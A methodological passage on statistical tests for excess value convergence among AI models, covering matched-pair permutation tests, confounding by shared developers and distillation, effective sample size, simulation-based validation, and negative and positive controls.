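A test for excess convergence should compare the fleet only with groups of similar capability. In the matched example, fleet models A, B, C and D are paired with P, Q, R and S respectively. If only capability matters, it's arbitrary which member of each pair has the fleet label. The analyst can therefore swap the labels within any combination of pairs. Each pair is either swapped or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, few enough to calculate the result exactly.

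To compute T for each arrangement, the analyst also needs the similarities between fleet models and other models' matches, such as A with Q. Suppose these balance, so that A is as similar to Q as B is to P, and likewise for the rest. The 16 results are then:

| Matched pairs swapped | Arrangements | Fleet similarity minus reference similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None (the real labels) | 1 | 0.14 |
| One | 4 | 0.065 to 0.077 |
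| Two | 6 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Three | 4 | −0.077 to −0.065 |
| All four | 1 | −0.14 |

The real labels give the largest difference of the 16 arrangements, so p = 1/16, or 0.0625. The test uses every arrangement, including the real one, so the analyst doesn't add 1 to the counts. An excess of 0.50 would give the same p-value. Four matched pairs can never reach the usual 5% level, because the smallest p-value they can give is 1/16.

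| Matched pairs | Arrangements | Smallest p, testing for an excess | Smallest p, testing in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

Five matched pairs can give a significant result only if the real arrangement beats all 31 others. With six pairs, the result is still significant if two other arrangements equal or beat the real one (p = 3/64, or 0.047). Six pairs is therefore a sensible minimum, and a two-sided test requires at least that many.

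An analyst with only four fleet models could shuffle within wider groups, known as *strata*. The two strongest fleet models and their matches form one stratum, and the other four models form the second. Each stratum has 6 ways of choosing two fleet models, so there are 36 arrangements in all. A free shuffle of all eight models has 70. The price is that the shuffled groups can differ more in capability:

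| Labels shuffled | Arrangements | Smallest p | Largest capability gap | Similarity gap it would cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within matched pairs | 16 | 0.0625 | 1.5 points | 0.04 |
| Within two strata of four | 36 | 0.028 | 3.5 points | 0.08 |
| Across all eight models | 70 | 0.014 | 8.5 points | 0.20 |

The last column uses the rate from the matching example, in which similarity rises by 0.024 for each point of average score. In the free shuffle, a group of the four strongest models could exceed the real excess of 0.14 because of capability alone, so the test might miss a real excess. If the fleet itself consisted of the strongest models, the free shuffle could instead count the effect of their capability as shared values. Strata are a reasonable compromise if the analyst sets their boundaries before looking at the similarities. The threshold from a stratified shuffle can also replace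 τ in the null-calibrated score, which then measures similarity beyond what capability explains.

### When the labels are not exchangeable

All these tests assume *exchangeability*, which means that under the null, the data would have been equally likely with the labels in any arrangement the shuffle allows. Random assignment can guarantee this in a clinical trial. Models were not randomly assigned to the fleet, so here exchangeability depends on the quality of the matching.

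Leftover differences in capability within matched pairs make the swap test invalid. Suppose there are six pairs, each fleet model scores 2 points more than its match, and similarity depends only on capability. The fleet's average similarity is then 0.048 higher than the reference set's. Any swap moves a stronger model into the reference set and makes the difference smaller, so the real arrangement ranks first of 64 and the p-value is 0.016, even though there is no excess convergence. Each 2-point gap is within the caliper of 3, and the matching looks good by eye. Noise in the similarities would make the false positive less certain, but it would still occur more than 5% of the time.

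The gaps matter because they all point the same way. In the worked example, the fleet model has the higher score in three of the four matched pairs, which accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.14. To correct for this, an analyst can choose matches so that the fleet model has the higher score in about half the pairs, or subtract the similarity that capability predicts before computing T. The prediction line must be fitted to whichever models have the reference label, so the analyst should refit it for every arrangement.

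Differences in reliability break exchangeability too, even when the benchmark scores agree exactly, so the analyst should equalise the reliabilities before running the shuffle.

### One fixed set of models

A small p-value from a shuffle applies to the models in the study. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *DV-Lens*, although they studied capability and not values. They grouped the parameters of 48 open-weight models by which output tokens they promote or suppress, then measured how much of the original weights was lost when the group's average replaced each member. Across the 48 models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.904 with performance on five benchmarks.

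To check whether the grouping mattered, a permutation test assigned parameters to groups at random 128 times, keeping group sizes fixed. The random groupings gave an average correlation of 0.216 (standard deviation 0.005). None came near the actual grouping's 0.904, so p = 1/129, or 0.008, the smallest value possible with 128 random groupings.

The shuffle regrouped the parameters but kept the same 48 models, so the p-value shows only that random groupings don't reproduce the correlation in those models. It doesn't measure how the correlation would vary in another 48. Cui and colleagues warn against treating the p-value as a significance test for a broader population of models or for unseen families.

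Another of their comparisons shows how much wider the uncertainty can be when the models vary. Grouping parameters by their raw weights, a simpler method, gave a correlation of 0.800, which is 0.104 lower than the new method's. When they resampled whole model families, the 95% interval for the new method's advantage ran from −0.023 to 0.311, so the advantage could be zero. This doesn't contradict the result for random groupings, which are a different baseline. Removing any one of the 17 families left the main correlation between 0.888 and 0.909, so no single family produced it. But the largest models in the set have about 14 billion parameters, so this check doesn't show whether the correlation would hold for frontier models.

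The same limit applies to a fleet of AI models whose values look alike. With six matched pairs, a p-value of 0.016 is evidence only about those 12 models. The next release from the same companies may come from different training data or a new set of rules for conduct, and the test only shuffles labels among the old models. To draw conclusions about future models, the analyst can fix the analysis now and repeat it on models released later, or treat the developers as a sample and resample them. With only four companies to resample, the resulting interval would be very rough.

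## Accounting for shared developers and base models

Matching models on capability doesn't remove the effects of a shared *lineage*. Two models may share a base model, developer or training data, or one may have learned from the other's answers. Any of these can make their values alike, whether the models are weak or strong.

When a developer fine-tunes two models from one base, both keep much of what the base learned in pre-training. In *distillation*, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, so the student may pick up the teacher's preferences along with its skills. Companies that never use each other's models may still post-train on the same public datasets. One company usually trains all its models towards the same rules of conduct.

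Shared data can have a strong effect by itself. In the token comparisons by Wu and colleagues, Pythia models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile, had an average excess similarity of 0.43 to one another at the output layer. RWKV models, which have a different architecture but were trained on the same data, were just as similar to Pythia. The figure was 0.35 for Cerebras-GPT, which was also trained on the Pile but by a different company with its own tokeniser and training recipe. It was 0.15 for models with no documented link.

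There is less evidence on values, and it is more mixed. In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, nine models predicted a user's choices from the user's earlier choices. Two models from the same developer gave the same answer 76.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for two models from different developers. In a regression that allowed for each model's general tendency to agree, the gap was 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 6.8). Ten of the 12 same-developer pairs were OpenAI's, so the estimate mostly describes one company. It also concerns how models interpret a user's values rather than the models' own values.

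A model's developer only roughly indicates its values. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) counted the values that models expressed in trade-offs on which they strongly disagreed. Models from the same developer generally had similar priorities, but for some values the individual model mattered more than the developer. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, stimulation, meaning novelty and challenge, was the top value for all six OpenAI models listed, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. It was also the top value for Kimi K2 and GLM-4-9B, which are from other developers. Two Hunyuan models had different top values.

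### A nuisance or the cause

A shared developer or base model confounds a test of whether rival companies arrived at the same values separately, but it may be the cause under study if the question is whether the models people use will make the same mistakes.

Suppose a fleet has three families of four models each. Value similarity averages 0.9 within families and 0.7 between them. Of the fleet's 66 pairs, 18 are within a family, so the overall average is 0.75. If the capability-matched null predicts 0.65, the excess is 0.10 over all pairs but 0.05 over pairs from different families. Both figures are worth reporting, because the first describes how alike the fleet is and the second how much of that likeness extends across families.

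### How twelve models can count as four

The same fleet shows how little information related models can add. If the similarities are free of noise, 0.7 of the variance in each value vector is shared by all twelve models, 0.2 is shared only within the model's family, and 0.1 is unique to the model.

An analyst who wants to know how models like these depart from the common ordering might average the twelve departures for each outcome. There are only three independent family parts in that average, so its variance is

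0.2/3 + 0.1/12 = 0.075

The departures of n unrelated models, each with a variance of 0.3, would have an average with variance 0.3/n. That equals 0.075 when n is 4, so the twelve models are worth four independent ones. In general,

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the family's share of the variance that isn't common to everyone, here 0.2/0.3. If similarity within families were 0.98 instead of 0.9, the effective number would be 3.2.

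Adding more models from the same families barely increases the effective number. Doubling each family to eight models raises it from 4 to 4.2, while adding a fourth family of four models raises it to 5.3.

Treating related models as independent can make p-values far too small. Suppose the three families don't overlap in capability, and models in the more capable families give more weight to animal welfare, but within each family capability and that weight are unrelated. The rank correlation across the twelve models will be about 0.90, and fewer than one in 5,000 shuffles that ignore family would match it. But the result depends on the order of the three families, which would line up this way by chance one time in six.

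The effective number of models also depends on what the analyst measures. Comparing larger and smaller models within the same family cancels out what the family shares, so twelve models can be quite informative.

### What the remedies cost

For the same twelve models, the usual remedies leave the following:

| Remedy | What remains | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Use only cross-developer pairs | 48 of 66 pairs | They compare only three pairs of families |
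| Keep one model per family | 3 models, 3 pairs | Almost no power |
| Add family terms to the regression | All 66 pairs | More coefficients to estimate from three families |
| Shuffle within families | 13,824 arrangements, down from 479 million | Can't test a feature that a whole family shares |
| Leave out one family at a time | 8 models and 28 pairs in each run | Shows whether one family drives the result, but gives no p-value |

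The easiest remedy is to compare only models from different developers, but the analyst must apply the same restriction to the reference set. Any pairs of related models left in that set will raise the baseline and hide some of the fleet's excess similarity.

Keeping **one model per family** avoids counting related models more than once, but the result can depend on which model the analyst keeps. There are 64 ways to choose one model from each of the three families, so it is better to run all 64 and report the range. The range shows how much the choice of model within these families matters, but not how much the result would change with three other families.

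**Family terms** keep all the data. The simplest version is

S_ij = α + βC_ij + δF_ij + e_ij

which is the earlier pair-level line with one extra term. F_ij is 1 if the two models belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. The coefficient δ estimates how much more alike relatives are than unrelated models of the same capability. If every fleet model comes from one company and no reference pair shares a company, F_ij is the same as fleet membership, and the regression can't separate them. A single term also treats all relatives alike, whether they share a base model or only a developer.

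Shuffling within families works well for testing a trend with capability, because models in the same family usually differ in capability. It is much less useful for testing fleet membership. If a fleet consists of three companies' models and the reference set comes from three other companies, every model in a family has the same label, so shuffling within families changes nothing. The analyst can instead swap whole families between the two groups, but six families allow only 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. The families must also be comparable in size and capability.

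### A correlation that came from family differences

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) shows how much within-family shuffling can change a result. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann tested whether models that represent different languages in similar ways also transfer skills between languages better. They fine-tuned 21 base models from five families on tasks in English, tested them in other languages, and compared the results with four measures of shared representation.

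Average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), which measures how similarly each neuron responds to the same sentence in two languages, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with transfer. The p-value was 0.0001 when the researchers shuffled transfer scores across all 21 models, but 0.405 when they shuffled scores only within families. About 40% of the within-family shuffles gave a correlation at least as high as the real one, so differences between families were enough to produce it.

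Another measure, interlingual local overlap (ILO), records how often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages. ILO's correlation with transfer was 0.90, and the p-value of that correlation rose only from 0.0001 to 0.014.

ANC may still be related to transfer within families despite the 0.405, because the test used the correlation across all 21 models, which mostly reflects the order of the families and isn't very sensitive to patterns inside them. In the four families with five models each, the correlations were 0.90, 1.00, 0.70 and −0.70. They average 0.475, and by a rough calculation, chance would give an average that high about 3% of the time. This is weak evidence because the calculation uses a statistic chosen after seeing the results, but it shows that an analyst interested in within-family trends should choose a statistic that measures them directly.

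Leaving out OPT, the only model family with no deliberate multilingual pre-training, lowered the ANC correlation from 0.84 to 0.64 and the ILO correlation from 0.90 to 0.78. Holmström and colleagues estimate that the effective sample size for comparisons between families is closer to five than 21.

### The One-Word Census

The October 2026 version of *The One-Word Census*, by Tapan Parikh, applies several of these remedies to 105 models from more than twenty labs. It measures word choice rather than values, and two models both answering "oak" when asked to name a tree is no evidence that they would make the same choice in a moral dilemma. But the answers are easy to compare exactly, and the study covers far more models than most research on values.

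Parikh gave each model 96 prompts of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", usually eight times each. In 28 categories, at least 80% of all replies were the same answer. For example, 95% of replies for trees were "oak" and 95% for tools were "hammer". Even when the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of replies were "serendipity".

To measure how conventional each model is, Parikh used *surprisal*, which is higher for answers that other models rarely give:

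s(a) = −log₂( (count(a) + 1) / (n + V) )

Here count(a) is how often the other models gave answer a, n is their total number of answers, and V is the number of different answers. Suppose the other models gave 832 answers, 790 of them "oak", and V is 8. "Oak" would score 0.09 bits, and a tree that no other model named would score 9.7. Each extra bit means an answer is half as likely. Average scores across all categories ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4.

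Steadiness confounds surprisal, as it does measures of value similarity. Models that gave more varied answers to the same prompt tended to have higher surprisal scores, with a correlation of 0.85. When Parikh scored only each model's most frequent answer, the ranking changed moderately (a rank correlation of 0.90 with the original), but Phi-4 and Opus 4.5 stayed at the two ends.

Models might agree only because they all favour common words. Parikh tested this with a null model that picks among the answers models gave, in proportion to how common each word is in ordinary text. The null model predicted that the most popular answer would make up 12% of replies on average, but it made up 63%. The most popular answer was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. For vegetables, "potato" made up only 4 of 828 answers, even though it is a more common word than "carrot".

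This null accounts for how common a word is in general but not for how often text presents it as an example of its category, so shared training text could still explain the agreement. Human habits don't fully explain it. In 20 categories with data from American students, the top answer made up 69% of the models' replies but only 36% of the students' first responses. The students were listing as many examples as they could, so the comparison isn't exact.

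Forcing a one-word reply could also create agreement, so Parikh repeated the questions without that limit and recorded the first answer in each reply. In this comparison, "oak" made up 94% of answers with the limit and 95% without it, while "rose" fell from 93% to 85%. The models' individual scores were less stable, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between the two versions. The most popular answer to some questions also changed. For painters, it changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh when the limit was removed.

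Parikh then tested whether newer models give more conventional answers, using 58 models from six major providers. Comparing each model only with others in its lineage gave a correlation of −0.27 between release order and surprisal (p = 0.042, from shuffling within lineages), so newer models seemed more conventional.

But the lineages mix large flagship models with small, fast ones. Google's, for example, starts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and later includes Gemini 3.6 Flash. When Parikh compared models only with others in the same lineage and tier, the correlation shrank to −0.12 (p = 0.42), leaving no clear trend across the panel. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models still became more conventional across releases, while some of the newest Claude models became less conventional. Without Claude, the tier-controlled correlation was −0.40 (p = 0.014), but Parikh chose to exclude Claude after seeing the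 data. Shuffling within families controls for differences between families, but not for confounds that vary within a family, such as model size.

Excluding related models hardly changed the ranking of how unusual each model was. When Parikh compared each model only with models outside its family, the new ranking correlated with the original at 0.993. The largest changes were in the 16-model GPT family, where GPT-5.6 Sol moved from 25th most unusual to 17th. In 200 comparisons against one randomly chosen model per family, the same three models were always the most unusual and Opus 4.5 was always the least.

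Relatives did share some unusual answers. Of the 93 models that had relatives in the study, 56 had a member of their own family as their nearest neighbour. A null model that preserved how often each model gave unpopular answers, and roughly how unpopular those answers were, predicted 43 such cases. The test for individual pairs was too weak to detect these links.

The study also shows why sharing a base model is an imperfect way to define a family. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base, but their surprisal scores were 1.61 and 3.23, and their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Post-training can also make models from different families more alike. After supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies), the share of OLMo 3.1 32B's answers that matched the most popular one rose from 23% to 54%, partly because the model learned to answer the question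 at all. The base model already ranked the popular answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance, so fine-tuning mostly seems to have strengthened an existing preference.

### Undisclosed distillation

All the remedies depend on knowing which models are related. If a company trains its model on a rival's answers and doesn't say so, the two models will be counted as separate families. Their similarity will stay in the cross-developer pairs, the family term won't account for it, and leaving out one family will still leave the other in the data.

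Distillation can bias the comparison in either direction. Distillation between two fleet models makes their values look as if they had converged independently. Distillation from a fleet model into several reference models raises the baseline similarity and can hide a real excess in the fleet.

Fingerprints such as the one Wu and colleagues developed can help find suspicious pairs of models, but they can't establish which model copied the other. The researchers tested five models that DeepSeek had made by training other developers' base models on answers from its R1 model. For each, they ranked 33 candidates by similarity. The true base was among the top two every time, but came first only once. When they removed the true base from the candidates, the closest match was still another model from the same developer. Shared training data can also produce a strong match without distillation, as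 it did for the Pile models.

A practical check is to treat models suspected of being linked as one family and repeat the analysis. In the earlier matching example, dropping the pair A and B, along with its counterpart P and Q, changes the excess only from 0.140 to 0.144. Dropping the pair doesn't fully remove the link, because if B learned from A, B's similarity to C partly repeats A's similarity to C. If every model in the fleet learned from the same undisclosed teacher, grouping them correctly would leave no cross-family pairs to analyse.

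## Checking the test on simulated fleets

Nobody knows how far the values of real models have converged, so an analyst who gets a wrong answer from the test may never notice. The analyst can check the test by simulating a fleet of models whose true similarity is known, running the whole analysis on it, and seeing whether the analysis recovers that similarity. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, explain that such experiments are most useful when data are messy or a method's assumptions are wrong. Both conditions are likely here. All the numbers for simulated models below are invented.

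### How a simulated value vector is built

The score that simulated model i gives to outcome k has four parts:

x_ik = wᵢsₖ + f_ik + d_ik + e_ik

- sₖ is the common part, the ordering that all models share, and the weight wᵢ is how strongly model i follows it.
- f_ik is the family part, which is the same for every model in a family.
- d_ik is the individual part.
- e_ik is noise, which shrinks as capability rises.

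Suppose the common part contributes a variance of about 0.6, and the family and individual parts 0.2 each. A model with true capability c, on a scale up to 100, has noise with a variance of (100 − c)/c, which makes its reliability c/100. Two models from different families then have a true correlation of 0.6. The attenuation formula gives an observed correlation of 0.54 if both have capability 90, and 0.30 if both have capability 50. Similarity rises with capability only because noise falls, so a good capability-matched test should find no excess.

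The weights must vary between models and between families. If they were all equal, every cross-family pair would have the same true similarity, and a list of 500 outcomes would measure it almost perfectly. The simulation would then show high power with only a handful of models. Similarity varies much more among real pairs, as it did in the study of character traits.

Linguists split data in a similar way when they compare related languages. *Computational Typology* (2025) gives each language a family component and a component of its own, and treats a language with no known relatives as a family of one. The same rule works for a developer with only one model in the study.

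The simulated fleet should also have the same family sizes and benchmark scores as the real one, including any outliers. In simulations reported in *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026), two t-tests for pair data and a bootstrap method rejected true null hypotheses too often when the predictor was heavily skewed.

### False positives and power

The analyst runs the following procedure twice, first with nothing planted and then with a known excess:

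```
set the planted excess: 0 in the first run, 0.13 in the second
set the random seed once
repeat 1,000 times:
    draw the common part and each family's part
    draw each model's weight, individual part and noise
    if the planted excess is above 0:
        give all fleet models an extra shared part with that variance
        shrink their individual parts by the same variance
    add error to each true capability to get a benchmark score
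    run the whole analysis: matching, baseline and shuffles
    record the estimated excess, its interval and the p-value
report the share of repetitions with p ≤ 0.05
```

In the first run, fleet models have no more in common than other models do, so every rejection is a mistake. The fraction of tests that reject is the *false-positive rate*, which should be no more than about 5%. In the second run, the true correlation between fleet models from different families is 0.73 instead of 0.60, and the fraction of tests that reject is the test's *power* to detect that difference. At a capability of 90, noise reduces the true difference of 0.13 to a measured excess of about 0.12.

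A simulated rate is itself an estimate. With R repetitions, a rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/R), which is 0.7 percentage points for a rate of 5% and 1,000 repetitions. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 medical statistics articles with simulations and found that 93 didn't mention this uncertainty. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) uses it to set a pass mark. A test passes if its false-positive rate is at most

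0.05 + 2√(0.05 × 0.95/R)

or 6.4% with 1,000 simulated datasets.

It helps to start with a case where the false-positive rate is known. Swapping labels within six perfectly matched pairs gives 64 arrangements, and the false-positive rate should be 3/64, or 4.7%. A simulated rate of 9% would point to a bug. With four matched pairs, the rejection rate will be zero in both runs, which shows that the design is useless before anyone pays for answers from real models.

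The analyst should also record how often the 95% interval contains the true excess. Graham ran this check for a regression on simulated data for pairs formed from 200 units. Intervals that treated the pairs as independent contained the true value only 52% to 79% of the time, depending on the coefficient, while intervals that accounted for pairs sharing a unit contained it 94% to 95% of the time.

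Simulations can expose problems even in established tests. In *Permutation tests for Poisson network regression*, Dekker and Krause (2026) studied double semi-partialling and a simpler shuffle on simulated networks of 20 to 100 people, where the outcome was a count, such as the number of messages sent. Tests that took their p-values from the normal curve rejected a true null hypothesis up to 96% of the time. Shuffling worked much better, but it could still fail when differences between individuals that the regression left out made the predictors correlated. These errors grew with network size.

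Adding terms for those individual differences brought the false-positive rate to between 3.5% and 7.0% in every condition. It also raised the power to detect an effect of 0.10 from at most 32% to at least 99.9%. Analysts can't simply add the same terms to a convergence test, because a free term for every fleet model can absorb the excess they want to measure.

### Adding faults one at a time

Once the test passes on clean data, the analyst predicts which way each realistic fault will move the result, then adds the faults. If the result moves the other way, either the code or the analyst's understanding of the method is wrong.

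The simulation has to add position bias to individual choices. It biases each model towards the first option, generates its answers, and fits the value vectors with the same software that will process the real data. If every model sees each pair of outcomes in the same single order, a bias shared only by the fleet models should produce a false excess. If the reference models are biased to the same degree, the excess should hardly change. Biases in different directions within the fleet should hide part of a real excess. Asking in both orders should remove most of these effects, which the simulation can confirm.

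To simulate **selective refusals**, the analyst can delete the 40% of outcomes whose common part is closest to zero, since these are neither obviously good nor obviously bad. If only the fleet models refuse them, the correlation between two fleet models with a capability of 90 rises from 0.54 to 0.65 over the remaining outcomes. This false excess of 0.11 is almost as large as the planted one. If only the reference models refuse, the baseline rises and hides a real excess of about the same size.

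**Covariate error** creates a false excess when the fleet is more capable than the reference set. In the earlier example, fleet models that scored 70 had a true average of 75, while reference models with the same score had a true average of 65. In this simulation, pairs at those levels correlate at about 0.45 and 0.39, so the test will show a false excess of 0.06. A fleet less capable than its reference set would show a false deficit.

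Collecting more data makes this error more likely. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 days of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, both of which rise in hot weather. When they controlled for people's noisy ratings of the heat instead of the actual temperature, ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. They also calculated that, for measures with a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the false-positive rate was 9% with 300 observations and 25% with 30,000, even though they assumed weaker correlations in the larger sample. The bias stays the same size as the sample grows, but the estimate becomes more precise, so the bias is more likely to be statistically significant.

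The simulation should then include the faults together. Refusals in the fleet and contaminated benchmark scores push the excess in opposite directions, so a test affected by both could pass because the errors happen to cancel. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates faults in AI judges and varies some of them jointly to catch failures that appear only in combination.

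### Why more outcomes add little power

When an analyst averages over several kinds of thing, adding more of one kind reduces only the error from that kind. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies this rule to ratings averaged over models, prompt templates and answer formats. In a convergence test, adding outcomes reduces the error from the choice of outcomes, but not the error from which models and families were in the study.

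Suppose each model has a general tendency to agree with others, half of it common to its family and half its own, each with a standard deviation of 0.04. (Weights that vary by about 0.125 at each level produce this among simulated models with a capability of 90.) The fleet and the reference set each have J families of m models, and the analyst compares only models from different families. With K outcomes, the variance of the estimated excess is roughly

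8 × (0.04²/J + 0.04²/(Jm)) + 0.11/K

The 8 is the factor of four from the earlier calculation for 14 models, doubled because the reference set adds its own errors. The last term is an approximation for the variances chosen above. It is small because both groups answer questions about the same outcomes, so much of the random error from choosing those outcomes cancels.

| Models in each group | Outcomes | Standard error | Power to detect an excess of 0.12 |
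|---|---|---|---|
| 4 families of 3 | 500 | 0.067 | 56% |
| 4 families of 3 | 1,000 | 0.066 | 57% |
| 4 families of 6 | 500 | 0.063 | 60% |
| 8 families of 3 | 500 | 0.049 | 80% |

With the four developers in Mazeika and colleagues' grid, even an infinitely long list of outcomes would raise the test's power only to 58%, so a longer list would do little to make the test more precise.

The power figures assume normally distributed errors, a one-sided test at the 5% level and a perfectly known effect of capability. A permutation test on a few families will usually have less power than those figures. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of discrimination by AI agents, estimates power by simulating its own randomization test instead of using a formula, and simulation is safer here too.

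*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a study can have many responses but too few models to estimate a correlation across them precisely. Its main comparison had 1,200 responses on each side and more than 99% power. But a correlation across its six models was −0.16, with a 95% interval from about −0.85 to 0.70. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% power would have taken about 29 models.

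When the list of outcomes is short, outcomes can add more error than models and families do. With 15 outcomes, the last term in the formula would be 0.0073, compared with 0.0043 for the models and families. *AMEL* (2026), a different kind of study, measured how earlier messages bias models' judgements and also found that items accounted for more of the variance (6.6%) than models did (2.6%). A small pilot can show which source of error is larger before the analyst decides where to spend money.

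The fleet and the reference set should answer the same questions, however many there are. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) estimates that using the same 80 items for every model reduced the smallest detectable difference between models by 41%.

The simulation must also match the conclusion the analyst wants to draw. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a study of methods for comparing brain activity patterns, separates conclusions about new subjects from conclusions about new experimental conditions. The pseudocode redraws both models and outcomes in every repetition, which suits a claim about other models and other outcomes. If the claim covers only the listed outcomes, the analyst should keep their common part fixed across repetitions.

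### Controls on real models

Simulated models contain only the problems the analyst thought of, so the test also needs to be tried on real answers. A *negative control* is a comparison in which the analyst expects no effect. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for controls that detect bias in medical research. The control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must be open to the same biases as the real comparison.

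To check a convergence test, the analyst can build a placebo fleet from reference models by unrelated developers and match it to the remaining reference models. If the real fleet consists of unusually strong models that refuse often, the placebo fleet should too. A randomly chosen fleet is about as capable as its reference set, so it won't reveal errors in the capability adjustment.

Bots and colleagues advise deciding in advance what will count as a null result. An analyst might accept a placebo excess between −0.03 and 0.03, if the estimate is precise enough to make that range meaningful. A pass doesn't prove that the method is sound, because opposing biases can cancel and produce a null result, as *Negative controls*, an article on the technique's pitfalls, warns. A failure isn't conclusive either, because the placebo models may share an undisclosed teacher.

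Checks on placebo fleets that share members provide less evidence than the same number of checks on fleets with no members in common. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) had a similar problem when it compared runs of the same undefended AI agent that differed only in their random seeds. The test found a significant difference in 3 of 52 comparisons, close to the 2.6 expected by chance. But many comparisons shared a run, so the paper concludes that this result neither shows nor rules out a faulty test.

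A *positive control* is a group of models that the test should flag. Candidates include models trained on the same text collection and copies of different base models trained towards the same persona. Comparing two halves of one model's answers can also check the similarity measure, since the halves should correlate at about 1 after correction for noise. *The One-Word Census* similarly used split runs to measure its noise.

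Very similar models are easy to detect, though, so finding them doesn't show that the test can detect a moderate excess. The extra similarity among models from one developer may be too hard to detect. In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, models from the same developer agreed only about 5 percentage points more often than models from different developers, so a small test that missed the difference might just lack power.

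Planting an excess of known size in real data avoids both problems. The analyst puts the placebo fleet's vectors on a common scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and mixes the same unrelated random vector q into each:

new vector = √(1 − t) × old vector + √t × q

This raises a correlation of r to r + t(1 − r). With r = 0.6 and t = 0.25, the new correlation is 0.7. The vectors keep the real models' quirks, but they are slightly too reliable because q contains no measurement noise. An analyst whose method corrects for noise should add the effect to the individual choices instead.

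*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* planted effects in real results to measure how well its tests detect a defence against attacks. For an agent running on Llama-3.1-8B, a randomization test reported an effect in 2.1% of trials with nothing planted, 27.6% with an effect of 2 percentage points, 65.0% with 3 points and 100% with 5. Planting excess value similarity of different sizes in the same way would show the smallest excess that the test can reliably detect in models like those in the fleet.

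### What to report

Other researchers can judge a claim of excess convergence only if the report states:

- **The null model**, including everything the models are assumed to share under it.
- **The reference set**, with each model's version, developer and known links to the fleet.
- **The capability covariate**, with its benchmarks, date, thinking mode, estimated error and rule for combining two scores.
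- **Exclusions** of models, outcomes or pairs, with the reason for each and whether the analyst decided on it before seeing the similarities.
- **The refusal rule**, with refusal rates for the fleet and the reference set and the result under other rules.
- **The shuffling scheme**, meaning which labels moved, within which groups, and how many arrangements were possible.
- **The size of the excess, with an interval.** In the first design in the table, an estimate of 0.12 would have a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.25. A one-sided p-value of 0.04 alone would hide how uncertain the size is.
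- **Every alternative analysis tried**, including those that found nothing.
- **The checks**, with the false-positive rate, power, results of both kinds of control, and code. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* provides a template for registering a simulation plan in advance.
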